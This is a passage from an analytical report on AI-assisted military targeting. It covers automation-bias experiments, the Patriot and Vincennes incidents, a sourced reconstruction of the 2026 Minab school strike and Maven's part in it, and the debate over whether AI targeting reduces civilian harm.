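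Requiring staff to search for evidence against a target addresses a different weakness, their tendency to ask for evidence that supports it. Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, told Fox News when he became US Central Command's first AI adviser that the military aimed to keep humans in the decision-making seat. Their decisions depend heavily on what they are given to read. If staff ask a language model for evidence that a building is a headquarters, they will probably get a page of it, even if the building is a clinic. The same model might have found the clinic's opening hours if someone had asked what else the building could be. The Decoder reports that some American targeting experts hope for an automatic check that would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

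Searching for evidence against a proposed target works best for buildings, which leave public traces. It would do little for a man misidentified because he borrowed his brother's phone, since the loan may not appear in any database. Staff should therefore record which sources they searched and how recent those were, so that a commander can tell whether a search found no objections or had no relevant data to draw on. A model told to produce objections will also produce weak ones, and reviewers may learn to skip them.

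Limiting the number of nominations per reviewer protects the time needed for the other safeguards. At half an hour per check, a reviewer could handle 16 in an eight-hour shift. Reviewers can still waste that time, and experiments on reliance suggest that people often follow a machine's advice even when they have the means to check it. The limit also has to hold when targets run short, and it protects nobody if nominations beyond it are approved automatically without review. An exception for a launcher about to fire is reasonable, but a family home that software has monitored for a week should not qualify.

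## How time pressure and machine advice affect human judgement

A reviewer with half an hour, a second source and the authority to refuse may still accept a wrong nomination because a machine made it. Psychologists studied this tendency first in aviation and later in hospitals, and a few have recently tested it with simulated military decisions.

### Bias, aversion and sensible trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error: acting on bad advice, and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. An officer makes the first error if software labels a warehouse in a port town a missile store and she approves the strike without noticing the fishing nets. She makes the second if she overlooks a family in the caretaker's flat because the software showed no people. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency,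 to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it would do better than a person. An analyst might dismiss a correct warning about a child in a courtyard because a dog had set off a false warning the week before.

Following a machine's advice is often sensible. Suppose an analyst correctly judges whether a building is military 70 percent of the time, the software does so 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the software is right is:

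(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

She should usually change her answer. If the software is right only 60 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.39, and she should usually keep it. An observer who sees her change her answer therefore can't tell whether she is biased without knowing how accurate she and the software are on that kind of target. Software can do much worse in unfamiliar terrain, as Project Maven's did, so an analyst who sensibly relied on it in one country could be badly misled in the next.

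Reliable software can also make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

### What haste does

An analyst with ten minutes left will look first at what is already on the screen, mostly the material that led to the nomination. Evidence against the nomination tends to take longer to find, because someone has to telephone a person who knows the port. Stress also narrows attention, so people use less of the information they have, according to earlier research reviewed in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023).

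Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to stay close to the first answer they see. Adjusting away from that answer takes effort, and people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner. An analyst who first reads the system's label, "missile store, 90 percent", might lower her estimate to 70 percent after seeing fishing nets on the quay, but she would have said 30 percent if she had seen the nets first.

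Fatigue presumably makes this worse. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that practical judgement is a finite resource. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure how fast judgement runs out, but if they are right, people apply less of it to the fortieth nomination of a night shift than to the first.

Reviewers may also approve a strike because they fear being blamed for delaying it. People generally blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, which ought to make a reviewer slow to approve. But when everyone before her has approved the target and the aircraft is burning fuel, refusing stands out more than approving. If she holds up a strike on a launcher that then fires, her colleagues will blame her, whereas if she approves a strike on a warehouse that turns out to be full of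 nets, she shares the blame with a dozen others. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

Swaroop's team tested the effect of time pressure by having online volunteers prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The volunteers worked through logical rules, with all the necessary information on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a countdown with a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle, and the others saw no clock.

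When the AI's recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people copied its wrong or inferior answers 41 percent of the time without time pressure and 59 percent with it. When they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, the rates were 36 and 44 percent. Answering first therefore seems to prevent much of the effect of time pressure, though the hurried group took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

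The hurried volunteers still did much better with the AI than without it. Time pressure cut the average score of unaided people from 0.66 to 0.51, where 1 is a perfect score, but the average for those who saw the recommendation at the start fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The AI alone would have scored 0.70, so people too rushed to solve the puzzles were right to rely on it. This is a good argument for using the software when a commander has to act quickly anyway, provided that it really is more accurate than his hurried staff.

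In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and they didn't copy the machine's advice significantly more often with the clock. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the clock kept working in much the same way after it disappeared. If targeting staff do this too, they may not return to careful checking on a quiet night after a busy one.

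Professionals also rely more on machine advice when hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of the aided estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was.

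The time limit didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and the time limit increased that weight. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation in an expert's estimates from one fortnight to the next.

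Other research has found that time pressure can reduce reliance on AI advice. In one study that Swaroop and colleagues describe, people answered first, then saw the AI's advice, and usually relied on it less if they had little time to reconsider. These results are consistent with the earlier ones if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer came first, which in Maven is the machine's label.

### Random advice about whom to kill

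In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online played the part of a drone operator. The researchers first reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, eight grey images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

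The robot's advice was random. When it differed from their answer, participants reversed that answer 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy, initially 72 percent in the laboratory, fell to 54 percent in the rounds where the advice differed. Online it fell from 65 to 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 68 percent of the time for a talking humanoid and 65 percent for a plain machine that displayed its advice as text.

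People also became more confident when the robot's answer matched theirs, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its answers were random and gave them no new information. In a targeting cell, an analyst who half suspects that a warehouse holds missiles could go to the validation board much surer of it because the software also classified it as a missile store.

The participants may not have been unreasonable to change their answers. The robot had told them it was fallible, but they weren't told how often it was wrong and never learned whether an answer had been correct. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident to begin with (about 49 points in the laboratory, compared with 66 for those who didn't). If they assumed that the robot was right 90 percent of the time, changing their answer made sense. They also kept some judgement of their own, as they were more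 likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, and less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

Staff need to know their software's measured error rate on the kind of target they are assessing. Otherwise they may assume the software is more accurate than it is. A longer deadline might not have helped these participants, who could already study the final image for as long as they liked.

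Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedure. A real analyst could look for another image of the site, but the participants could not see the missing symbol again. The experiment most closely resembles a situation in which staff no longer have time to look anything up.

### Friend or enemy

The largest of these studies, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether each of ten military aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They could then change their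 answer, and did so 23 percent of the time.

People who knew least about AI and had used it least changed their answers to follow its advice an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject. If they are right, giving army staff a one-day introduction to AI could make automation bias worse. But the survey compared different people and didn't train anyone, so its results don't establish what a course would do.

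A more basic problem with treating all this switching as bias is that many participants were practically guessing, and a person who is guessing loses very little by taking advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53 percent on a choice between two options. People switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time. But those rounds also had more hidden features and always came last, so time pressure may not have been the cause.

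Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the survey group about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been well tested as when it was still in training. The adviser's level of testing made little difference to the survey group.

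This is encouraging evidence that future officers can trust a machine selectively, but it is less clear that their training is the reason, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 percent, so the cadets had much better grounds for keeping their own answers. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit.

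The paper reports almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44 percent for the cadets and 45 percent for the public, but these figures can mislead. They are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in about half of those rounds, the researchers counted roughly nine in ten correct recommendations as rejected. Many of those "rejections" must have come from people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

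Another group of American cadets changed their minds far more readily. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025, *Robots in the moral loop*) studied 62 cadets who had spent three months in command-and-control exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48 percent changed their answer. The rate was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

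The West Point cadets could check the shape of a wing against a guide, but this question had no answer to look up. Some targeting decisions don't have one either. An officer who would catch the software mistaking a water tanker for a launcher may be much more easily swayed when it suggests how many civilian deaths a strike is worth.

### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three people. The Patriot's software tracks and classifies approaching objects, and the crew may have very little time to question the result. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because of the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

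Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). Aegis defends warships and can track, classify and fire at incoming threats with little human help. Patriot crews treated automatic operation as normal and tended to trust it, while the Navy expected its crews to choose how much to automate and to stay in control.

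On this account, automation bias can come from an organisation's rules as well as from an individual's psychology. If a soldier's training and console settings favour the automatic mode, he is doing what the army taught him when he follows it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two systems do different jobs and two accidents are too few to compare rates.

An Aegis crew made the opposite mistake in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a failure to trust the machine, because Aegis had correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Navy's inquiry made the narrower finding that the ship's recorded data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Either way, human control didn't protect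 the passengers, because the crew were frightened and had already decided what they were looking at.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

The experiments differ in who took part, how often the advice was wrong and how much time people had.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the advice | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | 316 online volunteers | Wrong or second-best 40% of the time | Suggested 60 seconds, or no clock |
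| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half the images | Limited for half the images |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online volunteers | Random | No limit on the final image |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Right or wrong at random | 10 or 7 seconds for the first answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Right or wrong at random | 10 or 7 seconds for the first answer |
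| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | No objectively right answer | No limit reported |

None of these studies tested working targeting staff. The cadets come closest, but they were students answering a survey or a dilemma, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Higher stakes could make real officers more careful, and earlier research suggests that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. But real stakes also bring the kind of stress that the Vincennes crew was under, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, so the studies' short time limits are less artificial than they look, although Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably wrong.

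A bigger difference is that the machine's advice in these studies was wrong very often. If 2 percent of real nominations are wrong and a reviewer handles 16 in a shift, she will see a wrong one about once every three shifts. After weeks of mostly correct nominations, she could come to think that checking is a waste of time. The laboratory results may therefore understate how often staff miss rare errors.

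Most of the experiments also lasted less than an hour, while targeting staff may use the same software for months. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. An analyst who learned from Maven what a missile store looks like may therefore be a poor independent check on Maven, even when working without it.

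Targeting is also done in teams, but almost all of the participants in these studies decided alone. A good team can correct a member who trusts the machine too much, if someone speaks up and the others listen. But each member may also assume that another has done the checking, as the reviewers did before the Belgrade embassy strike. We can't tell from these studies which is more common.

### Does automation free time for judgement?

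Defenders of these systems argue that they give people more time to think. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts used to spend nearly all their time gathering data. If an analyst spends 58 minutes of each hour collecting files and software cuts that to 30, her time for analysis rises from 2 minutes to 30. Wood and Rebera's view of judgement as a finite resource also supports the argument, because an officer who doesn't use up her concentration copying coordinates has more left for deciding whether to attack.

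Automation frees analysts' time, but the commander decides how they use it. He can have them examine the same number of targets more thoroughly, or he can ask for fifteen times as many and leave them the original two minutes for each. The speed figures that officials and vendors quote suggest that armies have mostly wanted more targets, though they don't show whether the time spent on each one changed.

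An army could measure how time pressure and the software affect its reviewers fairly cheaply by planting false nominations, as it would to test a single reviewer. In an exercise, it could give comparable teams the same set of nominations, with and without the software and at two speeds. It would record how many false nominations each team caught, how many good ones it wrongly refused, and which sources it opened before deciding. If a relaxed team catches 80 percent of the false nominations and a hurried one catches 60 percent, the army would need about 80 false nominations at each speed to have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, assuming the results are independent. The false nominations should make up only a small share of the total, or the teams will soon learn to expect them.

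The claim that software frees time for judgement would be right for the conditions tested if the teams using it caught more of the false nominations, opened more sources and kept doing so late in the shift, but not if they only finished sooner. The army would then have to repeat the test at the speed it expects to work in a war, because a result from 100 nominations a day is weak evidence of what would happen at 1,000.

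## The Minab school strike and the part AI played in it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful force in Iran's military. The American target database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

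The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, although the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran was at fault, and four months later he told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

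It is much harder to establish how the school became a target, because nearly all the accounts come from unnamed officials. The fullest is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Some of its sources took part in the Pentagon's inquiry, so they should know the evidence well, but they said they could share only part of it. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's report, so outsiders cannot check their account against it.

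### From naval base to school

Iran turned part of the base into a school roughly ten years before the war, though accounts of the date differ slightly. An Associated Press reconstruction, carried in The New Indian Express as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, puts the conversion more than a decade ago. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a dividing wall appears between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg concluded that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. These accounts can all be right if the work was done in stages.

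The Associated Press also found that the school and the base still lay inside one walled compound. If so, the shared outer wall may have made them look like a single site from above, despite the wall between them.

The school operated openly. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school had a website, was active on social media and appeared in Iranian business listings.

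A representative of Iran's teachers' unions told the Associated Press that the school was one of more than 30 with the same name, all for children whose families have close ties to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. An analyst could therefore have found real links between the building and the Guard that existed only because members' children went there. For example, officers arriving every morning could have been parents dropping off their children.

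### The 2019 note and the target database

In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the MIDB, the authoritative target database, so someone had to see the note, decide that it mattered and change the entry by hand. Nobody changed it, although analysts reviewed the building several times, The Decoder reports. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the MIDB.

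The Pentagon had known about the database's weaknesses for years. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in it. Its replacement, a more automated system called MARS, is overdue. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both systems, about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson answered only in general terms, pointing to its analysts' thorough work.

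Officials have given differing accounts of what the military had on record. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about physical modifications, but a US official told the Associated Press that internal military records had identified the building as a school years earlier, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*. A record identifying the building as a school should be enough to take it off a target list, while a remark about a new wall is a reason to take another look. The text of the note would settle this, but it is not public.

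The age of the satellite images is also puzzling. According to a New York Times report cited by The Free Press Journal, targeting officials used images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But by 2019, seven years before the strike, the walls had been up for at least two years and the play markings were visible in commercial images. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or too blurred to show the markings. They may also have shown a school that staff mistook for a naval building because the file described one.

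### The list for the first day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Pentagon officials had to choose strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy, which can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on US Central Command's list. Officials in the inquiry said the order left staff less time to choose targets.

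Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven Smart System under its old classification, along with many other possible targets. In earlier wars, people spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets and judging how each would serve the operation's objectives. With Maven, much of this took a few minutes. The Minab site was one of the targets recommended for the first day.

The site was already in the military's records as a Guard facility, and the accounts describe software sorting existing entries, so "recommended" does not mean that Maven discovered it. Bloomberg's sources do not say which of Maven's functions produced the recommendation, how high the site ranked, or whether a language model took part.

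After Maven's recommendation, the site still had to pass human review. The Free Press Journal reports that the investigators examined databases, images, messages and computer logs, and found that the people involved had remained highly confident that the site was a Guard facility. It is unclear whether anyone started vetting, the optional check of the intelligence on a target, or asked for a computer comparison of old and new images.

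No specialist in civilian harm looked at the site either. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to map the civilians around a target, assess who might be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Military Times, citing Politico, dates the cuts to February 2026, the month of the strike.

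Officials told Bloomberg that the review was also missing because of a decision to keep the civilian-harm staff out of planning and operations. Their review had become routine but was never mandatory. Even a team of ten would have missed the school if nobody had consulted them.

### The morning of 28 February

The school was hit on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The first American and Israeli strikes on the country began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A Minab resident who had spoken to four people with direct knowledge told the organisation that at about 10 a.m. staff began calling parents to collect their children. The government announced the closure of all schools about 15 minutes later. The provincial governor said the missiles struck the school at 10.45 a.m.

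Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks hit the two-storey building and its grounds. The Associated Press says the number of munitions that hit the school is unknown, though satellite images show damage to at least five buildings in the compound. This pattern of damage suggests the United States was attacking the whole compound and counted the school as part of it.

Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, who had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to a military object. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the missiles hit where the crews had aimed them, rather than straying from the base next door, and the description of the targeted building was years out of date. That would make this a currency error.

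By the evening, hospital staff had counted at least 108 bodies and warned that the number was probably too low. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths and later 168. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives the most detailed count. The group spent months checking public information and identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Of the 34 adults, 26 were school staff. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) gives more than 150 deaths, including 120 children.

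A count of identified victims is a minimum. Airwars lists one boy as missing because his family found only his shoe. The official Iranian figure of 168 could therefore be right, although no one has published a complete, verified list of names.

Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. The Associated Press's source said the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site, but took some time to confirm that the building was a school.

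### How well each claim is supported

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Fragments, in Zee News; officials, in the Los Angeles Times | Strong, but the US government has not confirmed it |
| Two Tomahawks hit it | Los Angeles Times | Unsettled; the Associated Press calls the number unknown |
| Walls separated the school from the base by 2017 | Satellite images, in the Los Angeles Times and Military Times | Strong; outsiders can check the images |
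| An analyst recorded changes in 2019 in an unlinked tool | Unnamed officials, in The Decoder and the Los Angeles Times | Likely; the Associated Press's source gives a similar account |
| Central Command used outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency | People briefed on early findings, in Military Times | Likely; several news organisations agree |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Officials in the inquiry, in the Los Angeles Times | Likely, but unnamed sources only |
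| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials in the inquiry, in the Los Angeles Times | Plausible; the details are not public |
| The target went through optional vetting | None either way, in The Decoder | Unknown |
| At least 123 children died | Victims' ages and identities, in Airwars | Strong |

A claim repeated in many articles can look better supported than it is. Zee News and The Free Press Journal both summarised Bloomberg. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times for its account of the 2019 note, but Bloomberg had reported it that June, so this is probably the same reporting. The Associated Press, CNN and Reuters did their own reporting, so the outdated intelligence is better established than the reliance on Maven.

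The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. The inquiry began in March, and Bloomberg's sources said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the same month that members of Congress wanted the findings made public.

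In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation was still officially under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. As the bill is described, the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon kept calling the investigation unfinished.

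Officials had not explained the strike by the time of the election. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item from 72news.ru relaying reporting by The Atlantic, noted that the causes of the strike had still not been named.

### Human error, Maven or both

Many people immediately suspected that AI was involved. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it.

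Albergotti reported a few days later that humans were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They believed that the compound was a deliberate target from Central Command's old list, and that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked the public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more images and documents than people.

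The later report of the 2019 note supports part of this explanation and corrects another part. People had let the entry go out of date long before anyone loaded it into Maven. But at least one analyst had noticed the changes, and the information stayed in a tool that the targeting staff did not use, so being better at spotting changes would not have fixed the problem.

Albergotti's argument about AI also depends on what the software is doing. A program that compares images of the school from 2012 and 2026 might well detect a new wall and a playground, but one that ranks a list of naval facilities by importance treats every site on the list as a naval facility. Central Command used Maven for something like ranking, and nobody has established that it also compared images of the school.

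The officials in the Pentagon's inquiry blamed a series of smaller failures, including old intelligence, the rush, staff cuts and overreliance on Maven. Their most specific evidence about Maven is that some people at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could therefore take the lack of a warning as a sign that the file was sound, which would be automation bias.

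That could explain why so many reviewers remained confident. But Bloomberg's sources spoke of "some" personnel, did not know why they expected this, and did not say whether any of those personnel had handled the Minab file. A simpler explanation is that the authoritative database listed the site as belonging to the Guard. Investigators could distinguish between these explanations by asking the people who approved the target what they thought Maven had checked, and by using computer logs to see which documents they opened.

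Palantir replied that neither the data in Maven nor the job of finding flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts say.

Palantir has a good argument that Maven did not malfunction. In the published accounts, Maven ranked a false entry as it would have ranked a true one, and did not misread an image or invent a target. But software that works as designed can still make a mistake more likely if it handles a thousand files in minutes and its users think it has checked them. Palantir's statement does not address what the company told those users, or whether the screen showed how old the evidence was. Some former senior officers now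 work for Palantir inside Central Command's headquarters, keeping the software running, so the company was well placed to learn what staff expected of the software.

After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, including errors that human reviewers missed. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible, or nearly so, before the war. It does not prove that Maven was defective without the check, since the government may never have asked for one.

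If the anomalies were real, other target files also contained errors. But the source gave no figures for files checked, errors found or false warnings. It is also unclear whether the tool can search the system that held the 2019 note. If it checks only the main database, it would find no inconsistency in the Minab entry.

Most likely, the outdated entry caused the mistake, and the haste that Maven made possible reduced the chance of someone catching it. Bad records can lead to a strike on the wrong building without any AI, as they did in Belgrade. Maven may still have mattered because a slower staff might have had a shorter target list for the first day. It is unknown whether that list would have included the Minab site, because nobody has published the ranking of targets.

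### What would have stopped the strike

A linked database would have shown the 2019 note to the people preparing the target. If the note identified a school, this would very probably have been enough. If it only described new walls, someone would still have had to read it, question it and order a closer look, in a week when staff were preparing more than 1,000 targets. The link would have worked best with a rule blocking any target that had an unresolved remark about a change of use until an analyst had answered it.

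It is harder to judge whether vetting would have helped, because one of the vetting agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency, had reportedly supplied the outdated information. It would have if the agencies had searched beyond the main database, and they had better access than Central Command to the tool that contained the note. If they had checked the site only against the main database, they would have approved the school as a target. They may even have vetted the site and missed the error.

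Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for targeting jobs. If commanders had ordered every target vetted, they might therefore have had too few people who knew how to do it.

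A fresh image would have given a careful analyst a good chance of seeing the school, because the pitch and the markings had been visible from above since at least 2018. Comparing it with an old image would have improved that chance by showing changes such as a new wall. But if staff had checked only that the building still existed, and not what it was used for, they would have confirmed the target.

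A web search was probably the easiest remedy, and there was plenty of public information about the Minab school to find. If each site took five minutes, 1,000 searches would take about 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 11 people. Staff needed to search by location, in Persian as well as English, to see what else was there. Searching for the name in the military file would have been useless, because the file named a Guard facility. To avoid typing secret targets into a public search engine, staff could have copied maps and business listings for all of Iran onto their own network and compared them with the target list.

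Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site. Its advantage over the other checks is that the specialists start by asking where the civilians are, and a school is one of the first things they would look for. The staff cuts made a thorough review of the whole list impossible. At half an hour per target, the one person left at Central Command would have needed 500 hours for 1,000 targets. The old team of ten would have needed 50 hours each, or more than six working days, so it would probably have started with sites in and near towns, and Minab would have been a reasonable one to check early.

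Another day of preparation, until 1 March, would have helped only if staff had used it to get new images or search public records, because the database entry had been wrong for years. The United States could have taken that day more easily than a force under attack could. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said that "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing" as haste in an emergency, especially in a war that a country starts by choice.

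The time of the attack also mattered. If the missiles had hit at night, the staff would have made the same mistake about the building, but the classrooms would have been empty.

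## Whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm

The Minab school was one target among thousands, so defenders of AI targeting can fairly ask critics to judge the technology on its whole record. Palantir maintains that Maven spares civilians, and in November 2026 a spokesperson called the company's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars.

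Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. AI can take in more information about a target than people can.
2. A force with more information attacks fewer wrong targets.
3. Staff spend the time that AI saves on checking.
4. Fewer civilians therefore die.

The strongest version of this argument compares AI with the people it assists, who make many mistakes. Analysts working without AI chose the wrong building in Belgrade, and the team in Kabul missed the children in the courtyard. Software can monitor the courtyard while the crew watches the car, and it doesn't tire by the eighth hour. A commander who knows where the civilians are can wait until they leave, use a smaller bomb or call off the strike. He can also destroy a missile launcher before it fires, which may save civilians on his own side. A force that gave up AI would probably keep bombing with less information about its targets.

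### What more information does

Maven searches more video and satellite images than any staff could review, but it can use only the records that someone has connected to it. At Minab, the analyst's note about the changed building was stored in a tool with no link to the target database.

Whether more information prevents mistakes depends on what it is about. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars by Namir Shabibi (2026), reports that Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid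 Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

AI's role is clearer here than in most strikes, though the account comes from a single book, Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then decided it was a threat. If the men were farm labourers, as Barakat says, that decision was an identity error. If Maven had missed the vehicle too, the men might have got home, or a human observer might have noticed it a minute later and drawn the same conclusion.

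A detector mainly locates objects. Suppose the observers at a raid see ten civilian vehicles and wrongly judge one of them hostile. If software shows them twenty and their judgement is no better, they will misjudge two. Information about who is in the vehicles would reduce these errors, and AI could supply some of it, for example by using recorded video to trace a car back to an olive press.

### Where the saved time goes

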